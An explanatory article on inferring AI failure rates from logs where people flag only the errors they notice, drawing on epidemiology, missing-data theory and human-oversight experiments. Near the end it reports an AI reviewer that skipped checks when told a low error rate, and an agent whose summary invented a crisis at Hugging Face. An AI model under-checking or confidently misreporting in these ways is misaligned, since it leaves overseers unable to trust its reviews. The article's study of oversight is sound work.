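# Inferring AI failure rates when humans only flag errors they happen to notice

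## What a log of flagged errors records and what it leaves out

Companies and regulators often estimate how frequently an AI system fails by counting the errors that people flagged, such as chatbot answers that got a thumbs-down, code changes that a developer sent back, and moments when a safety driver took over a self-driving car. This count mixes how often the system fails with how often people notice, and anyone assessing the system needs to separate the two. The errors people miss also tend to differ from the ones they catch. Epidemiologists faced the same problem in disease screening, as did survey statisticians with partly completed questionnaires, and many of the methods for dealing with it come from fields like these.

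A *failure* is an AI output or action that a complete and careful examination would show to be wrong or harmful, whether or not anyone performs one. The *failure rate*, written p, is the share of all outputs that are failures. A *reviewer* is anyone who could notice a failure, whether a paid rater or an ordinary user. A *flag* is any recorded sign that a reviewer objected, from a click on a thumbs-down button to an interruption. The *flag rate* is the share of all outputs that reviewers flagged.

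### The arithmetic of a flag rate

Suppose a coding agent produces 10,000 outputs and reviewers flag 300 of them, all correctly. The agent's failure rate is then at least 3%, and it is higher if any of the unflagged outputs contain errors.

Suppose the outputs contain 725 failures. Of these, 325 are conspicuous (the program crashes as soon as someone runs it), and reviewers notice 80% of them. The other 400 are subtle, such as a date calculation that is wrong only in leap years, and reviewers notice 10% of them.

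| | Failures | Share noticed | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 325 | 80% | 260 | 65 |
| Subtle | 400 | 10% | 40 | 360 |
| All | 725 | 41% | 300 | 425 |

The true failure rate is 7.25%, well over twice the flag rate. The flags also overrepresent conspicuous failures, which make up 87% of flagged failures but only 45% of all failures. A team that sets its priorities from the log will therefore mostly fix crashes.

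The 41% in the bottom row is the *detection rate*, written d: the probability that a failure gets a flag. Reviewers can also err in the other direction and object to an output that was fine. Write f for the *false-flag rate*, the share of sound outputs that reviewers flag. Every flag then comes from one of two places. Failures are a share p of all outputs, and reviewers flag a share d of them; sound outputs are the remaining 1 − p, and reviewers flag a share f of those. Hence

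flag rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

and, solving for p,

p = (flag rate − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists call the second formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in the same two steps, with "sensitivity" in place of d and "specificity" in place of 1 − f. They apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. With those values the formula gives a prevalence of 2.4%, so the raw rate was too high. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the separate study measured specificity on only 32 uninfected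 people.

As the HIV case illustrates, a raw rate can be too high or too low. It is too high exactly when false flags outnumber missed failures. Because sound outputs are usually numerous, even a small f can produce many false flags. If the coding agent's reviewers wrongly flagged 2.5% of sound outputs and caught 40% of failures, a flag rate of 3% would mean a failure rate of only 1.3%.

False flags are easier to deal with than missed failures, however, because they are all in the log. Someone can recheck the 300 flagged outputs and remove the mistaken flags. Finding the missed failures would mean checking the 9,700 outputs that nobody flagged, which is a much larger job. It therefore makes sense to set f to 0, as if someone had already removed the false flags, and look at what remains uncertain.

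What remains is a great deal. With f = 0 the formula reduces to p = flag rate / d, and the same 300 flags fit all of the following:

- If d = 1, the failure rate is 3%, and reviewers missed nothing.
- If d = 0.4, the failure rate is 7.5%, and reviewers missed 450 failures.
- If d = 0.1, the failure rate is 30%, and reviewers missed 2,700.

A fairly good agent with attentive reviewers and a bad agent with inattentive ones can leave the same flag log, so the log alone is not enough to tell them apart.

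### What it means for a rate to be identified

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. The failure rate is not identified from a flag log, because the log supplies only one number, the flag rate, and the identity contains three unknowns, p, d and f. Cleaning the flags removes f but leaves p and d unknown. Ten million outputs would give the flag rate to several decimal places but leave p as uncertain as before.

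With f = 0, the log identifies the product p·d, and since d cannot exceed 1, the failure rate must be at least 3%. The log gives no useful upper bound, because if d were also 3%, all 10,000 outputs would be failures. Edwards and colleagues note that, under the Rogan–Gladen formula, some pairs of sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate at any prevalence, so an analyst can discard them. A 3% flag rate rules out any pair in which d and f are both above 3% or both below it. Every other pair remains possible, apart from the case where d and f are equal. In that case, reviewers flag failures and sound outputs equally often, the formula's denominator is zero, and the flag rate carries no information about p.

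A log with no flags can look like good news. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check, rather than a person, decided which conversations had failed, but the arithmetic is the same. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while human review of the same batch confirmed 23 distinct defects. The developers had set the check to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, so d was effectively zero for defects of quality. A count of zero flags can't be corrected to estimate the number of defects, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

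When a check does flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate a range for the true failure rate. If the check flags 10% of conversations, catches between 18% and 22% of failures, and wrongly flags at most 5% of sound conversations, the range is 29% to 56%. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, because they assumed the false-flag rates and measured the share of recurring defect patterns caught, while the formula needs the share of individual failures caught.

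Medical device regulators have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device malfunctions and injuries, but the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that nobody can determine from these reports alone how common an event is. The reasons it lists closely match the terms of the identity. Under-reporting corresponds to a low d, and inaccurate or unverified reports correspond to an f above zero. The FDA also doesn't know how often people use each device, so it has no total to divide by. The coding agent's reviewers at least know their total, which is 10,000 outputs.

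### Silence, interruptions and ratings

The coding example has only one kind of gap, where a reviewer could have objected but didn't. Oversight logs have at least two other kinds, and the gaps don't always bias the estimated failure rate in the same direction.

When nobody flags an output, it may have been fine, or the reviewer may have missed an error or noticed one and not reported it. An analyst who counts every unflagged output as a success will underestimate the failure rate, unless there are enough false flags to offset the unreported errors. Unflagged failures can outnumber flagged ones. Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations for *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

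Whether an error is reported also depends on who is around to see it. In a 2023 letter complaining to the state about robotaxis that stopped in traffic lanes, San Francisco's transportation authority described the reported stops as "likely a fraction of the total" (quoted in California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people are on the street to see a stalled car, and many who do see one would not think to call the emergency line.

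Collections of AI failures have the same bias. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that public incident databases favour highly visible events, and recommends that analysts measure the failure rate separately, from tests with known error rates or from logs of near misses. The bias also affects research on unnoticed failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues failures in one agent system that continued for a time while status indicators looked normal, and lists among its limitations that the catalogue "contains only failures that *stopped* being silent".

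A reviewer who interrupts an AI acts before the outcome is known. Suppose a developer sees a coding agent about to delete a folder and stops it. The folder may have held the only copy of something important, or temporary files that nobody needed. Because the deletion never ran, the log records the developer's concern but not whether the deletion would have done any harm.

Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data like this, in which a human decision determines which outcomes people observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender he once advised. The company wanted to know how an automated system would have done in place of its loan officers, who had approved some applicants and refused others. If the system would have refused someone the officers approved, the company could check repayment records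 to see which decision was right. It had no repayment records for applicants the officers refused but the system would have approved.

The standard notation gives each case an outcome for each possible decision. Let Y(run) be 1 if the agent's action would cause harm when allowed to run, and 0 otherwise. Every action has a value of Y(run), even if someone stopped it, but observers see that value only for actions that went ahead. Interrupting an action therefore leaves doubt about an output that a reviewer singled out, whereas silence leaves doubt about the outputs that nobody flagged.

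An estimated failure rate will be too high if the analyst counts every interruption as a failure and the reviewers are cautious, as safety drivers are trained to be. It will be too low if the analyst counts only the harm that happened, because the interruptions prevented some harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives figures that show both errors. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator at the wheel. Each time the operator took over, the company re-ran its driving software in simulation from that moment to see where the car would have gone. If the simulated path crossed that of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved.

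The simulation produced no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Counting every takeover as an avoided collision would therefore have overstated the number of avoided collisions by a factor of about a thousand or more. That comparison is a little unfair, because the figure covers all takeovers and only a tiny fraction of them had to do with safety. The driving with an operator, together with 65,000 miles without one, produced 18 actual contacts. Simulation added another 29, so counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. A company ran these simulations on its own cars, and Schwall and colleagues call them informative but not definitive. Contacts also can't be equated with failures, because nearly all 47 involved an error or traffic violation by somebody else.

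California required companies to report such takeovers, or "disengagements", every year from 2014. By February 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Two months later it dropped them. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces replacements that include reports of system failures, cars stuck in traffic and hard braking. The change matters most for braking, where the rules set a numerical threshold. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. An instrument can record that whether or not the driver thought anything was wrong. Hard braking is a narrower measure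 than "failure", though, and a car can brake hard for a good reason.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record approval as well as complaints, but few people press them, and those who do are not typical users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of interactions that receive any feedback at 0.5% to 5% in deployed language-model products, and says dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. It cites one product where a plain average of the ratings implied that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. The 83% comes from a statistical correction rather than from someone checking the answers, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size.

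The same ratings can give a failure rate that is too high or too low, depending on the denominator. Suppose that, besides the 300 flags, users of the coding agent gave a thumbs-up to 200 of its 9,275 sound outputs. The flagged failures are 60% of the 500 rated outputs but 3% of all 10,000 outputs. The first figure is about eight times the true failure rate of 7.25%, and the second is less than half of it.

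Let p be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that get a thumbs-down, and u the share of sound outputs that get a thumbs-up, and assume that people rate honestly. The failure share among rated outputs is then p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·u), which is larger than p whenever d is larger than u, meaning that failures are more likely to be rated than sound outputs. The thumbs-down share among all outputs is p·d, which is smaller than p whenever some failures get no thumbs-down. Two teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the product from the same clicks if one divided by rated outputs and the other by all outputs.

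The thumbs-up count adds a second equation to the one from the flag log, but it also adds a third unknown, u, the rate at which satisfied users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the resulting problem for each topic that users ask about. The operator sees how many ratings arrived and how many were positive, and must infer the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. With two equations and three unknowns, infinitely many combinations fit the counts equally well.

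### Why the missing verdicts are not a random sample

This is a missing-data problem. Each of the 10,000 outputs has a true verdict, failure or sound, and the log contains that verdict for some outputs and a blank for the rest. Whether an analyst can safely ignore the blanks depends on why they are blank, a question that Rubin (1976) made central to the subject in *Inference and Missing Data*. Statisticians now sort the reasons into three categories derived from that paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin did not use the current name for the first category, and that later authors have defined the second in conflicting ways.

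Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the data, observed or unobserved. If reviewers examined every output and a storage fault then erased one verdict in fifty at random, the surviving verdicts would be a fair sample, and the share of failures among them would be a sound estimate of the failure rate p.

Data are *missing at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the log records. Despite the name, the missing values need not look random. Suppose a team thoroughly examines all 1,000 of the agent's changes to payment code and a randomly chosen tenth of its 9,000 other changes, and records a verdict on each change it examines. If the payment changes contain 125 failures and the others 600, the team should expect to find about 185 failures in the 1,900 changes it examined, or 9.7%. That is too high because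 the team examined a larger share of the riskier changes. But the log shows which changes touched payments, so the team can compute a rate for each group (12.5% and about 6.7%) and weight each by its share of all changes, which gives the correct rate of 7.25%.

Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, give the example of a school survey in which obese students are embarrassed to report their weight. A flag log is an extreme case because reviewers write something down only when they object. In the coding example, the verdict on a failure has a 41% chance of being logged, while the verdict on a sound output is never logged. Sorting the outputs by file or task does not remove the dependence, because even within payment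 code reviewers flag only failures.

Interruptions usually belong in this category too. A developer stops the agent because an action looks dangerous, often based on clues that are missing from the log. D'Amour makes the same observation about loan officers, whose decisions may rest on impressions that nobody wrote down. A log falls outside this category only if something other than the reviewer's suspicion determines which outputs get a verdict. In the payment-code example, the team chose what to examine by a fixed rule and recorded the good results along with the bad.

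The usual ways of handling blanks work badly here. An analyst who drops them keeps only the 300 failures and gets a failure rate of 100%. One who reports the flag rate treats every blank as "sound" and gets 3%. Standard statistical software uses more sophisticated methods, but Mohan and Pearl note that almost all of it assumes one of the two milder categories and gives no guarantee otherwise. They also show that data missing not at random can still identify some quantities if the analyst has a believable model of how the blanks arose, which for a flag log means a model of what reviewers notice.

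## What share of AI errors people notice

The coding example used assumed rates: reviewers noticed 80% of conspicuous failures and 10% of subtle ones. Several research teams have measured such rates, mostly by giving people AI work with errors the researchers already knew about. In most of these experiments, people missed roughly half or more of the errors, and the share they caught depended heavily on the kind of error.

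### What happened to 71 silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills build small functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two, and had an obvious defect in two. Participants could hand in their work only once it passed automated checks. The obvious defects made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The silent defects passed, but the instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

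The researchers had 71 usable attempts at a task with a silent defect, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). From records of what people typed, ran and asked the agent, the researchers worked out how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Looked beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
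| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 did only generic checking |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but didn't see what it meant |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but didn't repair it |

Another two attempts succeeded without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

Very few participants skipped checking, but far more checked the wrong thing, such as by rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have, even though cancellations were part of the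 task.

Asking people whether they check AI output therefore gives little idea of how many errors they catch. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said they check, for instance by comparing the output with other online sources. The programmers did extra checking in 92% of the attempts but fixed only 39% of the defects.

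The detection rate d also depends on which actions count as flags. A log of successful corrections would have captured 28 of the 71 defects. A log that also included complaints and failed repairs could have captured up to 32, or 45%.

The 39% average covers six very different bugs.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
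| Attendance | Drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

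Each task had only twelve attempts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the extremes. Standard 95% intervals are about 0% to 38% for the Conflicts bug and 43% to 95% for the Billing bug. Subtle errors therefore do not share a single detection rate, since all six defects passed the checks but people noticed some far more often than others. The researchers had not foreseen this spread because it did not show up when they piloted the tasks, so guesses of d based on reading a list of known errors may also be wrong.

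The experiment gives no comparable rate for the obvious defects, because people couldn't hand in work that failed a check. Real development is often similar. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. Such a developer won't notice a bug that the tests don't catch.

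### Catch rates in other experiments

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web to answer questions and run errands. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which six participants ran into, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

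In the second study, participants judged finished answers using a summary of what the agent had done. They caught 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when it was a short text with citations, and 65% when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

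The third study compared an improved checklist with the agent's ordinary step-by-step record. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with each display. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the checklist.

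Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample of 86 programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, and some researchers have suggested that people review assertions instead of the full program. Each programmer judged ten AI-written assertions, half of them wrong. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions, about what a coin toss would achieve, and rejected 26% of the correct ones.

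With d = 0.49 and f = 0.26, a flag carries little information. If a tenth of the assertions were wrong, reviewers like these would flag 28% of all assertions, and more than four in five of those flags would be false. Rechecking the flags would solve that problem only if the rechecker were a better judge than the original reviewers.

Physicians seem to have done even worse. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics handled 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%.

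The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and they must have edited some of the others without fixing the error. A hospital that counted every edit as a caught error would conclude that its physicians caught 55% to 65% of errors, about twice the real share.

Corrections can also understate what people notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could partly tell the two apart. But when they could revise their own ratings of the same videos, they did so in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. The revisions alone therefore give almost no sign that the experts noticed the planted errors.

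### Confidence is a poor guide

The experiments provide little evidence that reviewers know when they are likely to have missed something, so an analyst may not be able to treat the outputs they were sure about as settled and look harder only at the rest. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix the defect in 43 attempts. In 34 of these (79%), they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly changed from bug to bug, even though the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

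Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them. Low-quality comments raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25, and programmers were less accurate with them than with good comments.

The improved checklist in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had a similar effect. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 on average with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the checklist. People who used the checklist and caught the error averaged only 4.2. The samples are tiny, but a tool that makes reviewers more confident without helping them catch more errors could easily look like an improvement to a company that evaluates it by asking its staff.

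Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were better clues in the programming experiment. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. They also rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught it (4.14 against 3.49 out of 5). That rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people may use the scale differently.

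### Failures in ordinary use

All of these experiments put people in an artificial situation. Chat logs show what people do when nobody has asked them to look for errors, but someone has to decide afterwards which conversations failed.

Potts and Sudhof used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Three models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user corrects AI". One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, then read a summary of each conversation's tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it. It labelled 63% of the conversations as failures. Of these, 12% were visible, meaning that the user objected, asked again or showed frustration. Another 9% were mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some problems but not others. The remaining 79%, the figure mentioned earlier,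 contained no overt sign of trouble.

It is hard to know how far to trust these labels. When Opus and a second model, GPT-5.4, read the same summary of tags, they gave the same label in 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations. Agreement fell to 86% when each worked from the raw conversation instead. On the "factual error" tag, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Because these figures compare models with each other, a mistake that both models tend to make would count as agreement. Some labels also depend on a guess about what the user wanted, which the user may never have made clear.

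Silence is also weak evidence that the user noticed nothing. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying. In 63% of all conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object in a later one. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures was 50% instead of 79%. Whether silent users noticed an error hardly matters for calculations from a flag log, because a user who notices an error and leaves has still not flagged it. Counted this way, users reacted to at least one problem in about 21% of failed conversations overall and about half of those with more than one user message, but the share who noticed a problem could be much higher.

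Because the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were again invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the share of invisible failures is much less so, because these test conversations had no user who could have reacted to the new answers.

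Failures can also go unnoticed for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes an agent system that worked as a personal assistant, running about 40 scheduled jobs and sending its owner summaries and analyses. In eight weeks the developer documented 22 incidents, which had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case an assistant's replies all arrived blank, and in the 60-day case a backup kept failing. In another case, error messages leaked into the material that a language model was supposed to summarise, and the model confidently reported a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened.

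A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents, while the system's 4,286 automated tests discovered almost none. The 70% is a share of discoveries, not a detection rate, because the catalogue left out failures that were still silent and any that the tests had caught in time. The developer also suspects that the system's owner was unusually attentive. The long delays show that a detection rate needs a time limit, since someone who looked at the log after a month would have counted the backup as working.

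*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments that a person ran with several AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. Other agents corrected some of the rest before they reached the person, so a log of human objections alone would omit those errors even if the person had been perfectly alert.

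### Which errors get through

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers know exactly which outputs are wrong, but participants know they are being studied, and errors are unusually common. Two-thirds of the agent's programs in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues contained a defect, as did half of the assertions and 4 of the 18 drafts for physicians. People who keep meeting errors have more reason to look for them, so these catch rates may be higher than in ordinary work. They could also be lower, because people may check more carefully when their own project depends on the result. One of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. The chat logs capture natural behaviour, but the verdicts about what failed are uncertain.

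Both kinds of evidence still suggest that people mostly notice obvious errors, such as a failed test or a blank reply. The errors they miss most are in outputs that look finished and pass the usual checks but are wrong in a detail nobody thought to examine. In the chat logs, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see it break. A related type of invisible failure, in which the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, was most typical of creative writing.

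Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that the reviewer has to recognise that something is missing. Consistent with this, the teaching-video experts disagreed with 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the planted false negatives.

People are much better at noticing errors when they already know the right answer. The same review cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and five of six physicians removed the passage. That is only one error and six people, but the result is not surprising, since physicians usually know whether they applied a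 splint. An audit of 50 drafts in the same study also found six omissions. When physicians wrote the notes for those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time, so the six omissions may not all have been errors.

Because of this variation, an average detection rate is a poor summary. The average d depends on the mix of errors, and the 39% in the programming experiment reflects a mix the researchers chose, with each of the six bugs appearing about equally often. Suppose the coding agent with 300 flags in 10,000 outputs made only two kinds of error, and reviewers caught 8% of one kind and 75% of the other, as with the Conflicts and Billing bugs. If four-fifths of its errors were the harder kind to notice, d would be about 22% and the failure rate about 14%. If four-fifths were the easier kind, d would be about 62% and the failure rate about 5%. Dividing by the published 39%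 would give 7.6% in both cases. To choose the right divisor, the analyst would need to know how common the hard-to-notice errors are, but most of those are missing from the log.

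## Why the noticed share changes over time and between systems

A flag log could still be useful for comparisons even if nobody knows the detection rate. Suppose the coding agent's flag rate falls from 3% to 1.5% after an update. If reviewers notice the same share of failures as before, the failure rate has halved, whatever that share is. With false flags removed, and with 1 and 2 standing for before and after,

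flag rate₁ / flag rate₂ = (p₁·d₁) / (p₂·d₂)

and the detection rates cancel when d₁ = d₂. The same formula applies to two products in the same month.

If d instead fell from 40% to 20%, the agent fails as often as before the update. A fall in flags proves an improvement only if the detection rate fell by a smaller factor than the flags did, which here means d must still be more than half its old value.

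The noticed share, d, can fall even when reviewers behave as before. In the earlier example, reviewers noticed 80% of the agent's 325 conspicuous failures and 10% of its 400 subtle ones. Suppose the developers fix four-fifths of the conspicuous failures and none of the subtle ones. The agent now produces 465 failures, of which reviewers flag 92 (52 conspicuous and 40 subtle). Flags have fallen by 69% but failures by only 36%, because d has dropped from 41% to 20%. Teams that use their flag logs to decide what to fix will tend to cause this drop, and training a model on flagged errors can too.

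### How much checking is worth the time

Reviewers also adjust to the system they are reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a theory of search that US Navy analysts developed in the 1940s to work out how long a sensible person would spend checking AI drafts.

In the model, a draft contains at most one defect that matters, with probability p. The reviewer decides in advance to check for V minutes. If there is a defect, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean κ, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a defect takes R minutes and always works, while a missed defect costs someone c minutes later on. The reviewer never flags a sound draft, knows the true p, and chooses V to minimise the expected total:

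V + p·[(1 − e^(−V/κ))·R + e^(−V/κ)·c]

One more minute of checking finds a defect with probability of about p·e^(−V/κ)/κ, and each defect found saves c − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when that expected saving has shrunk to the minute it costs, which happens when

p·e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of all drafts that go out with a missed defect. The right side does not contain p, so this share is the same whether the AI is good or bad. Lijo calls it q†. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes, then q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. When p is below q†, checking isn't worth the time, so the reviewer stops checking.

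With those values, the formulas give the following:

| True failure rate | Checking time | Caught (share of all drafts) | Missed (share of all drafts) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 9.15% | 0.85% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 4.15% | 0.85% | 83% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 1.15% | 0.85% | 57.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.15% | 0.85% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

When the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, failures become five times rarer but flags become eight times rarer. Halving the failure rate to 1% then cuts flags by 87%. The drop in flags therefore overstates the improvement, and does so more as the system gets better. People who use the finished work see no improvement between the first row and the fourth, because reviewers check less as the AI improves.

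In the model, two systems with the same failure rate can also get different numbers of flags. Suppose two agents both fail 5% of the time, but finding a defect takes 5 minutes in one agent's work and 20 in the other's. For the agent that is harder to check, q† is 3.4%, so reviewers catch defects in only 1.6% of its drafts, compared with 4.15% for the other agent. A buyer comparing the two logs would probably choose the agent that is harder to check, because it has fewer than half as many flags.

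The share of missed defects stays constant only under certain assumptions. If reviewers stop at the first defect they find instead of reading for a fixed time, Lijo calculates that the missed share falls slightly as failures become more common, from 0.84% at a 2% failure rate to 0.60% at a 30% failure rate. The share also changes if detection isn't exponential. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on people, so the table is better used to illustrate how far d could move than to correct real logs.

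### When reviewers trust the system too much

Lijo's ideal reviewer knows the failure rate, but a real one has to guess it, partly from the errors they have noticed so far. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time and the reviewer believes it fails 1% of the time. The reviewer catches defects in 1.5% of drafts and misses them in 8.5%, ten times the share they would miss if their belief were correct. A reviewer who knew the true rate would also flag 1.5% of drafts if the agent failed 2.4% of the time.

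Overrating the AI saves this reviewer about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft once the later effects of the extra defects are included. The exact figures assume exponential detection, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who overrates the AI checks no more than a well-informed one and misses at least as much.

Lijo then tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. In one comparison, the reviewer was given 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure that Lijo had inserted. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up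 nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and caught only 3 errors. In a further version, the prompt also warned the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the stated error rate unverified but still checked nothing.

The experiment fits the gradual decline in the table less well. When given truthful error rates, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases. It usually checked nothing at a stated rate of 2% and always checked everything at 10% or higher. The prices in the prompt made a full check worthwhile above 4.5%. If a company relied on a reviewer like this, its detection rate could collapse as its drafting model improved. But the experiment tested a single model acting on prices written into its prompt, so it is not direct evidence about people.

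Some evidence suggests that people's attention also fades. In the programming experiment, participants detected errors less often after a task where the agent's code had been correct. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test involving the company's coding agent, which by default used to ask the user's permission before each action. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

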